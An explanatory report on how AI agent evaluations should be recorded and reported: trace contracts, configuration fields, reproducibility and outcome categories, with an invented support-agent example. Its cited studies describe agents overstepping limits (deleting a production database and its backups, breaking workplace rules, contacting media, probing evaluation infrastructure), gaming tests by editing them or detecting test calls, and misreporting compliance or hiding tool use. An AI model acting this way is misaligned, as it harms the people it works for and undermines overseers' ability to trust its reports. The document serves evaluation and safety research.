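# Reporting standards for evaluations of AI agents

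## What an agent evaluation report has to show

An AI agent is a language model, together with the program around it, that takes actions over several steps using tools such as a search engine, a company database, an email account or a command line. In an agent evaluation report, testers describe what they tested, what happened, and how certain their figures are. Readers use the report to decide whether to deploy the agent, which permissions to give it, or which of two versions to prefer. Many benchmarks still grade agents mainly by the share of tasks they complete, which leaves out much of what these readers need. A reporting standard is an attempt to specify what else a report should include.

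### From answers to actions

An evaluator can compare a question-answering model's text with a reference answer, and a wrong answer usually does no damage until somebody acts on it. An agent works in a loop. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026) describes a pass in which the agent collects an observation from its environment, retrieves relevant memory, proposes an action, checks the proposal against any validators the system has, and executes it through a tool. The execution changes both the environment and the memory that the next pass starts from, so small errors can compound. Runs of the same task can also differ, because the model samples its output and the tools do not always respond the same way.

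Some agents can keep calling a model or a tool without an effective limit. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) scanned the source code of 6,549 agent projects for loops that could do this and confirmed 68 of them in 47 projects. In one, the program kept calling the model as long as its output included a web search request, with no cap on the number of calls or the time, and each pass added to the message history that the next call had to process. The count covers loops that the code permits, so it doesn't measure how often running agents enter them, but it does show that some developers ship agents without a reliable stopping rule.

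An agent's actions also have side effects. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental businesses. According to the founder's account in Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, a single request to the company's cloud provider removed the database and the backups, and the outage lasted 30 hours. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) attributes the deletion to the agent's misreading of a routine task. The damage depended on the permissions around the model as well as on the model's decision, because the provider's system let the same request delete the backups.

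Broken rules are harder to spot, since the work may come out exactly as the user asked. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 open models office work in simulated organisations, using 97 scenarios in which the agent cannot both reach the goal and follow a workplace rule. For instance, a payment needs two signatures but has only one, so the agent must either break the rule or leave the task unfinished. Agents broke the rule in 32.2% of runs on average when it was in an internal document, and in 4.7% when the user stated the same rule in the instruction. Telling the agents to keep going until the task was done raised those figures to 43.6% and 8.5%. Ignorance of the rule explains very little of this, since in 98.3% of the document-rule violations by agents told to keep going, the rule had appeared in a tool result before the agent first used a work tool.

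These rates do not apply to agents in general. Under the same pressure and document rules, individual models ranged from 1.0% to 89.7%, and Lee and colleagues tested no proprietary models. In *Low Reasoning Effort Is Enough for Routine Office Work by Language-Model Agents* (2026), two versions of GPT-5.6 followed the rules in all 840 runs of a different set of office tasks. (Zero violations in a group of 84 runs is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true violation rate of up to 3.5%.) These results suggest that rule-keeping varies enough between models and set-ups that an evaluator has to measure it for the particular agent being evaluated.

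### The March 2026 proposal

*A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration* (Paduraru, Bouruc and Stefanescu, March 2026) provides a format for reporting such measurements. The format is meant for systems in which a coordinating program directs several agents, but its basic definitions work equally well for a single agent.

Their unit of measurement is the run, meaning one execution of one task under one configuration, one seed and one operating condition. In notation:

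Exec(task, configuration, seed, disturbance)

The configuration covers the model, its prompts and tools, and the rules and policy checks around it. The seed is a number that fixes the randomness the evaluator controls. Other randomness may remain, so two runs with the same seed can still differ. The disturbance is anything the evaluator deliberately alters or breaks during the run. Describing a run by these three parts makes clear what a comparison holds constant. An evaluator can change only the seed to see how much the results vary by chance, or only the disturbance to see how the agent copes with it. An evaluator who changes only the permissions and policy checks is comparing governance variants, which are different arrangements of those controls around the same agent.

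Each run produces a trace, a step-by-step record of messages, tool calls, results and policy decisions. Paduraru and colleagues say the trace should identify, for every step, which agent acted and in what role, what it did, what came back, and which evidence supports the claims it made. The trace should also record which of the rules that applied at that step the agent broke, how serious the breach was, and what the system did in response, such as retrying or blocking the action. It can store identifiers and redacted parameters instead of full content to limit the storage of private data.

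The rules are called contracts, and a computer can check them. Step contracts apply to a single entry in the trace, for example "this agent may call only the services on its list". Trace contracts apply to a whole run, or to the run up to some point. One trace contract, "verify before acting", requires a verification step within the last *h* steps before any outside call that has side effects. Another detects loops. The evaluator defines a quantity Φ that stands for the remaining work, such as unresolved subtasks plus pending approvals plus active retries, and the contract requires Φ to fall at least once in any stretch of *w* steps unless the run ends. An agent that replans endlessly without doing anything will break this contract, and the evaluator can detect that without reading the transcript.

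A run counts as a contract failure if it breaks at least one trace contract. With *I*ₖ(τ) equal to 1 when trace τ satisfies contract *k* and 0 when it does not:

Fail(τ) = 1 if *I*ₖ(τ) = 0 for at least one trace contract *k*; otherwise Fail(τ) = 0

A run that breaks even one trace contract has failed, even if it keeps all the others. Adding trace contracts can therefore raise the failure rate but never lower it, so the rate means little without the list of contracts. A broken step contract does not by itself make the run a contract failure. An evaluator who wants it to count must also write it as a trace contract, such as "no step in this run calls a service off the list".

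Paduraru and colleagues would test each task under three operating conditions. Nominal runs have no disturbances. In fault injection, the evaluator makes tools, retrieval or memory fail in realistic ways, such as a service timing out, returning half an answer or serving stale data. In searched perturbation, the evaluator searches for small disturbances that cause the agent to break a contract, within a fixed limit on total disturbance. The proposal calls this last condition adversarial, meaning that the evaluator picks the worst case, which doesn't require a malicious person. A report should not average results across the three conditions, because the disturbances in searched perturbation are selected for causing failures, and the resulting failure rate does not estimate how often the agent will fail in ordinary service.

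The recommended report then consists of five artifacts:

- A nominal table gives task success, the share of runs that never terminate, and the steps, tool calls and tokens (the units of text a model processes) for each governance variant.
- A fault-injection table gives how often the system detected an injected fault and responded to it in time, along with what the policy layer did with the actions the agent proposed.
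- Robustness curves plot task success against the limit on the cost of disturbances, for at least two categories of task.
- A contract-violation profile ranks the contracts by how often runs broke them and adds where in a run the first breach tends to come.
- Counterexamples are a few short, reproducible failures, each with its trigger, the first contract broken and the steps around the breach.

Confidence intervals accompany the rates, and where chance matters the nominal table adds a measure over repeated runs.

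When Paduraru and colleagues presented this method at ENASE, a software engineering conference, in May 2026, they wrote that a full empirical study was under way but did not report one. No later study in which they apply the format seems to have appeared by early December. A companion paper at the same conference, *Trace-to-Logic Assurance for Agentic AI* (Paduraru, Macovei and Stefanescu, 2026), addresses a separate problem, how to mine probabilistic rules from traces. It is therefore unknown whether reports in this format lead to better decisions, and whether writing good contracts is practical for teams. The case for the format rests on its logic and on other researchers' measurements of some of what it covers.

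### Why task success and contract failure stand side by side

The most important of those parts is the distinction between task success, meaning that the run achieved the task's objective, and following the rules. A run can succeed at the task and still be a contract failure because it broke a rule, or it can fail at the task without breaking any.

Lee and colleagues tested one model on the same task twice and saw it succeed by breaking a rule in one run and fail while following every rule in the other. Gemma 4 12B, a small open model from Google, had to pay out a research grant that needed two signatures and had only one. When the two-signature rule was in an internal document, the model first stopped and reported that the payment was waiting for a signature. After the test program told it twice to continue, it released the money through an exception meant only for re-sending payments that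 a bank had returned, which made the run a task success but a contract failure. When the same rule was in the user's instruction, the model still declined to pay after six such reminders, so it failed the task without breaking any rules. A report that gave only success rates would rank the first run above the second.

The agent's own account would not have corrected the ranking. After making the payment, the model reported that it had proceeded "as per the documentation". Lee and colleagues examined 20 violations by another model, Gemma 4 26B, and found that it had falsely reported compliance in 12 of them. This is a good reason to judge contracts from tool logs and the state of the system afterwards, as they did, and to check the agent's closing message too.

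*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) re-examined runs from τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated airline and retail customer service. Between 27% and 78% of the runs that the benchmark had scored as successes involved at least one violation, depending on the model and the domain. In retail, Mistral-Large-3 beat Kimi-K2-Thinking by 68% to 61% under the original scoring, but lost by 16% to 27% when only successes without violations counted. A language model judged the runs, and the researchers checked all 131 of the flagged airline successes by hand, upholding about 94% to 95% for each model. However, they defined violations to include more than broken contracts, such as misreading the customer's wishes or leaving a question unanswered.

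*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) reports a similar result that should be read more cautiously. Of 58 runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, that earned a perfect outcome score on the successor benchmark τ²-bench, 48 broke at least one procedure. In one, a customer asked the agent to cancel duplicate flight bookings. The agent cancelled the right ones, but it wrote to the customer and called a tool in the same message, which its instructions forbade. That rule about message format accounted for 449 of 723 violations, so the share of runs with a violation is a poor measure of danger. In the same study, OpenAI's o4-mini skipped required identity checks 7 times, which is rarer but much more serious. A contract-failure rate needs a breakdown by contract and by severity before anyone can act on it.

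A single score that combines the two measures, such as Cao and colleagues' count of successes that pass every check, is useful for ranking but cannot replace the separate figures. In every *Unfinished-Bench* task that has a rule, an agent can reach the goal only by breaking the rule, so the combined score would always be zero. It would not distinguish an agent that kept the rule from one that broke it to reach the goal, which is the difference a cautious deployer most wants to see. *ContractBench* (2026) also keeps two measurements, testing whether an agent reaches its goal and whether it respects constraints that one tool's output places on later steps, such as a value that expires or that the agent must pass on unchanged.

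### An invented example

Suppose a retailer is testing a support agent that reads customer email, queries a customer database and a shipping service, and drafts replies. The agent and all its figures are invented, though the setting resembles a scenario that Paduraru and colleagues use to motivate their framework.

The test set has 40 tasks, ten in each of the four categories that the proposal suggests:

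- In the tool-use tasks, a customer asks where a parcel is and the agent has to look it up.
- The multi-step planning tasks need several lookups in a sensible order, for example when half of an order has arrived and the customer wants to change the rest.
- In the policy-constrained tasks a privacy or consent rule limits what the reply may contain.
- The misuse tasks are emails that the agent should refuse, such as a request for another customer's home address.

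Under the proposal, every task should include some untrusted input and at least one point where a tool could plausibly fail. Here the email is the untrusted input, and the database and the shipping service are the tools that could fail.

The evaluators run each task with 5 seeds, which gives 40 × 5 = 200 runs for each governance variant under each operating condition, with 50 runs in each category. Comparing two variants under all three conditions would take 1,200 runs. Each set of 200 runs covers only 40 different tasks, and repeated runs on the same email are likely to give similar results, so the set carries less information than runs on 200 separate emails would. Because the categories are the same size, misuse makes up a quarter of the test set, but presumably far less of a real inbox. The overall success rate therefore does not predict how the agent would do on an ordinary day's mail.

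## Recording exactly what was tested

Suppose the invented support agent succeeds more often under one governance variant than under another. The policy checks explain the difference only if everything else stayed the same, and readers need a record of both configurations to judge whether it did. That record has to describe more than the model. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, write the tested system as

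S = (M, H, E, U)

where M is the model, H the harness, E the environment it acts in, and U the person or institution that delegates the task. "Harness" is another word for the scaffold, the program around the model with its prompts, tools, memory, retries and stopping rules. A change to the scaffold or the environment can alter the score while the model stays the same.

### How computing resources moved a score

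The amount of processor power and memory that a test machine gives an agent can affect its score. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reported results on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, under six resource settings with the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks. At the strictest setting, each container (the isolated environment for one task) got exactly the resources that the benchmark recommends, and the system killed it as soon as it exceeded them. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher at the loosest setting, which had no cap.

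Up to about three times the recommended allowance, extra resources mostly prevented crashes. The share of tasks lost to infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the success rate changed by no more than noise, because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. Above that level, the tasks became easier. Infrastructure errors fell by another 1.6 points while success rose by almost 4 points, because agents could install large software packages and run tests that need a lot of memory. On one statistical task, some models begin by installing the standard Python data-science packages, and under a tight limit they run out of memory before writing any of the solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and never reach the limit. The resource limit could therefore change which of two models scores higher.

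The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, a set of bug-fixing tasks from real code repositories, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic saw an effect in the same direction in several of its own models but has not rigorously tested other companies' models. It advises doubting leaderboard gaps below 3 points until the configurations are documented and matched. It also recommends specifying the guaranteed allocation and the kill limit separately, because if the two are equal, a momentary spike in memory use can kill the container.

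### The fields of the record

The entry for the model should give the exact version string, or a hash (a digital fingerprint) of the weights if the model is open, because a provider can serve several versions under one product name. It should also give the sampling settings and the reasoning setting, which controls how much the model works through a problem before it answers. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) describes a hypothetical clinical study that tests GPT-4o mini with no reasoning option, tools or web search. The study's abstract concludes that "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis", and a doctor who reads only the abstract can't tell that the finding concerns a small, older model tested without those features.

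A report should also give the scaffold's version, preferably as a commit identifier, which specifies one exact state of the code. Epoch AI reports Terminal-Bench results for each combination of model and agent program because the program can greatly affect performance. If a report leaves the scaffold out, readers may credit the model with a gain that came from an extra retry or a better file-editing tool.

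A report should quote prompts word for word, including any messages that the test program sends during a run. In Lee and colleagues' tests, agents broke rules more often when told to keep going, and a reader who did not know about that message would mistake the higher rate for the agents' ordinary behaviour.

For each tool, the evaluator should list its version, the description given to the model and the tool's permissions. Descriptions are easy to forget because they are often in a separate file, but the model relies on them to determine what it can do. Permissions matter most when something goes wrong, as when PocketOS lost its backups.

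The policy version identifies the rules that the policy layer applied when it allowed, rewrote or blocked an action. Without it, readers can mistake the effect of a stricter rule for a better-behaved model, and evaluators who compare governance variants cannot show which variant produced which runs.

The environment image is a saved copy of the operating system, files and software that each run starts from. Software that a task depends on can change after the benchmark's release, and the tasks themselves contain mistakes. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and released the corrected set as version 2.1. Across 19 agents, scores rose by up to 12 points, although the ranking hardly changed. A report that gives only "Terminal-Bench 2" as the version therefore omits a detail that can affect the score more than the choice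 between two leading agents. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench have since adopted version numbers that show how an update affects old results. If the first number changes, evaluators must rerun the agents; if the second changes, they need only regrade the existing runs; if the third changes, they can reuse the old scores.

The reset procedure determines whether one run can affect the next. If the support agent's database keeps an address that was changed in an earlier run, the agent faces a different task in a later run, and the evaluators may mistake the effects of the leftover data for inconsistency in the agent.

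Network access affects both scores and safety. An agent with web access may find a published solution, and Terminal-Bench dropped two tasks from version 4.0 because their solutions were public. Zhu and Cai describe a more serious problem from an August 2026 Anthropic incident report. Pre-release models took unauthorised actions on the live internet because an outside party's test environment was misconfigured or intentionally had internet access. The testers had deliberately run these models without cyber safeguards. Evaluators should record what the agent could reach and whether that included real people or services.

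A report should state the time and token limits, because an agent that reaches one may fail a task it could otherwise have completed. Terminal-Bench 4.0 allows 8 hours for every task, so the strongest models rarely run out of time. Claude Sonnet 5 still sometimes hit the time limit or its cap on output tokens. It used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5, and the maintainers note that they had not enabled a higher output cap that might have helped. Knowing the limits lets readers see that some of its failures may reflect the cap. The report should also state the number of attempts per task.

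A report should document the grader as carefully as the agent. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports that grading errors in τ-bench distorted a measure of whether agents know when they will fail. When the answer key was wrong, an agent that was confident and right looked overconfident. If a language model does the grading, the record should include that model's version and its full instructions. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends using the same graders and scoring criteria for every system under comparison, and checking automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample.

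Readers need the test date to judge how far a tested model lagged behind the best one available. Gringras and Salahshoor measured this lag in academic papers, using the best public model at the time of testing, but had to estimate the test date for most papers. The median lag was 10.45 points on a capability index, more than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Among the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model with an index score, the median was 3.52 points. The difference may come partly from the estimated dates and partly from the kind of researcher who reports a test date. The time of day may matter too. Anthropic noticed that pass rates fluctuated over the day, probably because hosted models respond more slowly under heavy traffic, but did not measure the effect.

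A record of human intervention should list every approval, hint, correction and manual restart. Even systems described as autonomous often depend on people. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 systems that automate parts of scientific research and found that 21 involved a person at one or more points, for instance to choose the topic or approve each step. If a report omits this help, readers will expect the agent to work without it.

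The record should state what each random seed controls, such as the order of incoming emails or the timing of a simulated delay, and whether the model provider accepts a seed at all. Runs with the same seed can still differ, and without this information a reader may mistake an ordinary difference for an error.

### Three aims that need different records

"Reproducible" can mean that somebody else can run the code, that they get the same statistics, or that they can replay one particular run.

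To run the code, an outsider needs the scaffold, the environment image, the task files and either the tools or working substitutes for them. The outsider has succeeded in running it if the program finishes, even if the success rate is completely different from the reported one.

An outsider who wants to obtain the same statistics also needs every setting that could shift the results, including the model version, the limits, the grader and the number of runs. The exact seeds matter less, because a fresh set should give a similar average, though chance affects how similar. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified with three models and two scaffolds. A score based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run was used. The standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature 0, which is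 supposed to remove randomness from the model's choice of words.

The invented example gives a sense of scale. If the support agent's true success rate were 80%, then at 95% confidence two evaluations of 200 runs each could differ by chance by about

1.96 × √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 200) ≈ 0.078

or roughly 8 points. This is a slight overestimate when both evaluations use the same 40 tasks and some tasks are harder than others, because the mix of tasks then adds no variation. A second team whose result was 5 points lower would have no reason to suspect an error.

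Replaying a run requires its full trace, including the model's outputs and the tools' responses. The replay program uses these in place of live calls, so it can reproduce a failure even after the provider has withdrawn the model. Summary statistics can't be used to replay a run, and a seed is unreliable if the model's output can vary under the same seed.

### How often reports disclose these items

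The audit by Ding and colleagues shows why the three aims should be kept separate. Of the 24 research systems, 20 had released their code (83%) and 17 their prompts (71%), but only 9 had released seeds or execution traces (38%). The 38% includes both ResearchAgent, which had released seeds but no traces, and ChemCrow, which had released traces but no seeds, although only ChemCrow's release would let someone follow what happened in a run. The audit did not test whether the released code works, so the 83% shows only that outsiders can try to run it. One person classified the systems from the full papers. A second person classified ten of them from their abstracts alone and agreed on the released materials in 90% of cases. The sample is small and covers one kind of agent, so 38% is a poor estimate for agents in general.

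Larger audits of model evaluations found that basic settings are often missing too. In *EVALUATION CARDS*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered about 102,000 public results for 5,816 models. Their reproducibility check looks mainly at five settings: temperature, top-p (another control on randomness), the maximum number of tokens, the prompt template and the reasoning setting. At least one required setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Where a developer and an outside party had both reported a result, the outside parties filled in 16.6% of the fields and the developers none. These figures cover only public records, and some evaluators presumably knew the settings but did not publish them.

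When more than one organisation reported the same metric, the scores differed by more than the 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. When reports omit the settings, readers cannot tell whether such a gap comes from a different prompt, a different token limit or a mistake.

Academic papers do somewhat better on individual items. In Gringras and Salahshoor's audit, 18.4% of full texts stated when the evaluation took place. Among papers on models with a reasoning mode, 21.2% of full texts said whether it was on, but only 2.2% of abstracts did.

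### What the existing schemes ask for

Evaluators can build on existing schemes, which serve different purposes. Zhu and Cai wrote theirs for agents that act on outside systems. The Minimal Reproducible Evaluation Package comes from research on systems that predict how an environment will respond to actions, and Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose it in an appendix to *Agentic World Modeling*. Evaluation Cards combine public information about models, benchmarks and results into one record. Gringras and Salahshoor offer VERSIO-AI v1.2, a 13-item checklist for studies that test a named model on an applied task, as a candidate specification open to comment.

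The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has the broadest remit of these bodies. Its draft voluntary guidance, NIST AI 800-2, covers automated benchmark evaluations of both language models and agents. NIST released the initial public draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March, according to its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. That draft still seems to be the current text, and the International Network's guidance linked to it in July. The table's NIST entry relies on Princeton's account of the draft.

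| Scheme | What it asks for | What an agent evaluator should add or check |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and Cai's six objects | Model with sampling and reasoning settings; scaffold; environment, including reset, network access and credentials; outcomes split into attempted, completed, policy-compliant and externally verified; repeated trials, costs, delays, interventions and severity of failures; traces | Seeds, dates, hardware, policy version |
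| Minimal Reproducible Evaluation Package (Chu and colleagues) | Exact commits for the environment and task set; traces that allow replay; types of failure; confidence intervals and score distributions; the conditions tested | Model version and settings, scaffold version |
| Evaluation Cards (Reuel and colleagues) | A five-part account from design to publication, with a check on model settings | Tools, environment and policy version, since the check centres on model settings |
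| VERSIO-AI (Gringras and Salahshoor) | 13 items based on the tested configuration, which covers matters such as reasoning mode, tools, scaffold, temperature and prompts | Permissions and policy checks, which matter less when a model only answers questions |
| NIST AI 800-2 draft, as described by Princeton University | Protocol settings, including trials per item; overall and item-level results; transcripts, as an emerging practice; qualified claims | Repeated runs as a requirement, and tests under faults |

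Zhu and Cai's list is the best starting point for an agent. It covers credentials and effects on other people, and an evaluator can fill its gaps with four more entries. Recording exact commits, as in the Minimal Reproducible Evaluation Package, would make the list's environment entry more precise. The International Network's guidance doesn't cover agent evaluations and refers readers elsewhere, including to the NIST draft, but one of its rules also works well for agents. Evaluators who adjust the protocol as they go should log what they changed, why, and how the change affected the results.

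People don't fill in long forms, which is a reasonable objection to recording this much detail. Reuel and colleagues note that earlier documentation schemes of this kind saw little uptake, and they designed Evaluation Cards to draw on existing records and to remain useful when incomplete. An agent's test program already has the values for most fields in a configuration record, so it can write them to a file at the start of each run. A person then needs to enter only a few, mainly human intervention and the reasons for any changes.

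### A record for the invented example

The following record covers the 200 nominal runs of the support agent under one governance variant. The agent, the software names and all the values are invented. The second variant's record should differ only in the policy entry and the dates. Alternating the two variants over the same days would remove the difference in dates.

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
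| Model | Example-LM, version 2026-09-15; reasoning setting "medium"; temperature 0.7 |
| Scaffold | Support-agent 3.2, commit 8f41c07; two retries per failed tool call; stops after 30 steps |
| Prompts | System prompt 14, full text attached; no further messages from the test program |
| Tools | Customer database client 2.1, read only; shipping client 1.8, read only; reply-drafting tool 1.0, cannot send; tool descriptions attached |
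| Policy | Variant A, policy file 6, full text attached |
| Tasks | Support-set 1.0; 40 tasks, ten in each of four categories |
| Environment | Container image with hash beginning 3be9; includes simulated database and mailbox |
| Reset | Fresh copy of the image, database and mailbox before every run |
| Network access | Model provider only; simulated shipping service; no real customers or live accounts |
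| Computing resources | Two processor cores; 4 GB of memory guaranteed, container killed at 12 GB; ten runs at a time |
| Limits | 15 minutes and 60,000 output tokens per run; one attempt per task and seed |
| Graders | Database-checking script 1.3; Example-Judge, version 2026-08-01, for the text of replies, with instructions attached; two people also graded 40 of the replies |
| Dates | 9 to 11 November 2026, with start times spread over day and night |
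| Human intervention | No approvals or hints; an evaluator restarted three runs after a machine failure, and the run log identifies them |
| Seeds | 1 to 5; they fix the order of the mailbox and the simulated shipping delays; the model provider accepts no seed |
| Traces | All 200 runs plus the three interrupted ones, with model outputs and tool responses |

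## Deciding what counts as success, failure and a safe stop

The record for the invented support agent shows how the evaluators ran it, but not how they will classify each finished run. They should write the classification rules before the first run, because an evaluator who has already seen the results can easily put a doubtful run in whichever category favours the agent. Two teams that sort the same traces by different rules will also publish different rates.

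Six categories are enough for most evaluations:

| Category | Rule | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid run | The evaluators' equipment or task set-up failed, so the run did not test what they intended | A test machine breaks down halfway through |
| Out-of-scope effect | An action outside the approved scope took effect, whether or not the agent finished the task | The agent opens the record of a customer who has nothing to do with the email |
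| Completion within scope | The agent achieved the objective by permitted means | The draft gives the right delivery date |
| Safe stop | The agent declared the task infeasible or asked an approved person | The order is missing from the database, and the agent refers the email to a colleague |
| Exhausted budget | The run reached its limit on steps, time or tokens | The agent is still looking up parcels at step 30 |
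| Other failure | Anything else | The draft gives the wrong date |

The evaluators go down the table and give each run the first category that fits. If the agent opened a stranger's record and then drafted a perfect reply, they classify the run as an out-of-scope effect, even though it is also a task success. The categories don't replace the contract-failure rate, since a completion within scope can still break a procedural rule. A termination rate can't replace the categories either. Paduraru and colleagues, for example, count a run as terminated whether it ends in completion, a safe abort or an explicit report of failure.

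The objective of the invented misuse tasks is to refuse, so a correct refusal counts as a completion rather than a safe stop. A run counts as budget exhaustion if the agent uses more memory than its published limit, and as invalid if the machine breaks down under a normal load. Without this distinction, evaluators could discard runs that the agent had crashed.

Invalid runs don't count towards the success rate, but the report should still describe any harmful behaviour in them. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a hacking test that was impossible to solve because AISI had misconfigured it. The model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure, which set off a security alert but did no damage. Although the run can't measure hacking skill, it is very useful to anyone deciding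 whether to give the model internet access.

### Defining the scope

Evaluators can't fairly fault an agent for going outside a scope they never defined. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, told OpenAI's Astra model that a chess game would test its "ability to play chess". Astra used a chess engine in all 20 runs and never disclosed it. Hoang then added a file defining the model's own ability as its knowledge and reasoning, and Astra used the engine in none of five runs. Five runs is a small sample, but chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Using the engine in the first 20 runs could count as cheating or as ordinary tool use, depending on how the prompt is read, but hiding it is a fault on either reading.

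The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, found similar ambiguity in its own prompts. On CVE-Bench, where an agent has to exploit a known software flaw, the prompt forbade looking up further information about the flaw, but the evaluators thought downloading the program's source code was reasonable. The new prompt allows the source code but forbids published analyses and exploits. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends stating all the rules evaluators intend to enforce, and no others.

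The scope should also specify whom the agent may ask for help. In a sandboxed test from Anthropic's Claude 4 system card, an agent contacted regulators and the media on its own initiative. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) treats this as an out-of-scope effect because the operator had not approved that kind of escalation.

### Why blocked attempts need their own entry

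Suppose the support agent tries to change a customer's address. The database client is read-only, so the attempt fails and the run continues, perhaps to a good reply. If the evaluators log only the effects of the agent's actions, the results will not show the attempt, and readers cannot tell whether the agent respected its scope or the permissions stopped it.

Bouke separates the two with a simple product:

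*e* = *a* × *b*

Here *a* is the probability that the agent makes an out-of-scope attempt at a given point in an ongoing run, and *b* is the probability that such an attempt takes effect. Their product *e* is the probability of an out-of-scope effect, which Bouke calls an escape, at that point. Halving either factor halves *e*, but developers mainly influence *a*, through training and instructions, while the operator of the environment mainly influences *b*, through permissions and isolation.

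Two studies that Bouke reviewed show that how often a model attempts prohibited actions can differ widely from how often its attempts succeed. In one, a model attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs and carried them out in 41%, or about half of the runs with an attempt. In the other, a model made an attempt in 23 of 25 runs (92%) but succeeded in only 3 (12%). Judged by effects alone, the second model looks more than three times as safe, yet it made attempts in a larger share of its runs. The tasks differed, so the figures can't be used to rank the models, but they show that a low rate of effects can come almost entirely from a strong boundary.

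The same reasoning applies to the office-task study in which two versions of GPT-5.6 broke no rules in 840 runs. Bouke points out that the test program blocked the prohibited tools, so no violation could have taken effect however often the agents tried. The study did log blocked attempts and found that agents probed the rules more at the highest reasoning setting.

Neither factor is a fixed property of the agent or the environment. An agent may try harder after one block and give up after another, and some attempts are easier to stop than others. An evaluator who measures *a* in one environment therefore can't assume it will be the same in another.

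### Attempts and the attempt budget

In Bouke's model, an attempt is one unit of activity within a run, such as a tool call or a turn of conversation. The attempt budget, *K*, is the largest number of attempts that a run allows. At each attempt the run may end in completion, with probability *s*, in a safe stop, with probability *g*, or in an escape, with probability *e*; otherwise it continues. If those probabilities stay constant, the chance of an escape within the budget is

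*F*(*K*) = (*e* / *h*) × [1 − (1 − *h*)^*K*], where *h* = *s* + *g* + *e*

The bracket gives the chance that the run has ended by attempt *K*, and *e*/*h* is the share of endings that are escapes.

Bouke's example has a budget of 10 attempts, no safe stops, and equal chances of completion and escape on each attempt. If each chance is 0.01, the probability of an escape within the budget is 0.5 × (1 − 0.98¹⁰), or about 9.1% (Bouke gives 9.2%). If each chance is 0.10, the probability is 0.5 × (1 − 0.80¹⁰), or 44.6%. With an unlimited budget, both probabilities would reach 50%. The first is lower only because 82% of those runs are still unfinished after 10 attempts. With a budget of 100 attempts, it would rise to about 43%, so an evaluator who reported 9% without giving the budget could badly mislead someone planning longer runs.

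Constant probabilities are a convenient assumption, but real agents may well change their behaviour as attempts fail. Evaluators can avoid this assumption by publishing how many runs ended in each way at each attempt. A run that exhausts its budget counts as unfinished in that calculation, since nobody knows how it would have ended.

The report has to define the attempt unit, because a risk per tool call is not comparable with a risk per minute. For the invented support agent, the obvious unit is one step, and the budget is 30 steps. The scaffold retries a failed tool call up to twice, so even with one call per step, 30 steps could produce 90 calls. The evaluators should therefore state that automatic retries don't count as new attempts. The configuration record also needs to include whether the agent knows its budget. An agent that knows it has two steps left may take a risk that it would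 not take with twenty, so its results may not carry over to a different budget.

### How a way to stop changes the results

If a task cannot be completed within scope, *s* is zero, and only a safe stop can end a run before an escape does. With an illustrative escape probability of 0.05 per attempt, 40% of runs would end in an escape within ten attempts if the agent never stopped safely. If it also had a 0.20 chance of stopping safely at each attempt, that share would fall to 19%, even though its chance of escaping per attempt was the same.

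In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) tested this kind of situation with coding tasks that no honest agent could pass. They took tasks from SWE-bench and LiveCodeBench, another coding benchmark, and altered the tests to contradict the written specification. In the "conflicting" version, tests required different results for the same input. The instructions told agents to put the specification first, so any pass meant the agent had cheated. Some agents edited the tests despite instructions not to. Others wrote code that counted how often the tests had called it and changed its answer accordingly.

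GPT-5 cheated on 54% of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks. When the researchers let agents end the run by submitting a phrase that flagged the task for a person, GPT-5's cheating rate fell to 9%, and the rate for o3, another OpenAI model, fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. Scores on the original, solvable tasks dropped only slightly. The models date from 2025, so the rates are out of date, but the experiment shows that one feature of the scaffold can change a result several-fold.

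*ImpossibleBench* doesn't show exactly why the flag reduced cheating. Bouke notes that it may have led agents to stop before they cheated or made them less inclined to try at all. The paper did not report flagged runs as a separate outcome, so its totals can't distinguish between the two explanations.

On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% to 1% when the prompt told it to stop and explain if a test was flawed. Allowing several submissions with feedback raised the average cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 33% to 38%, and the pass rate on the original tasks from 80% to 83%. A report should therefore describe the stop option and the number of submissions allowed, as well as the prompts.

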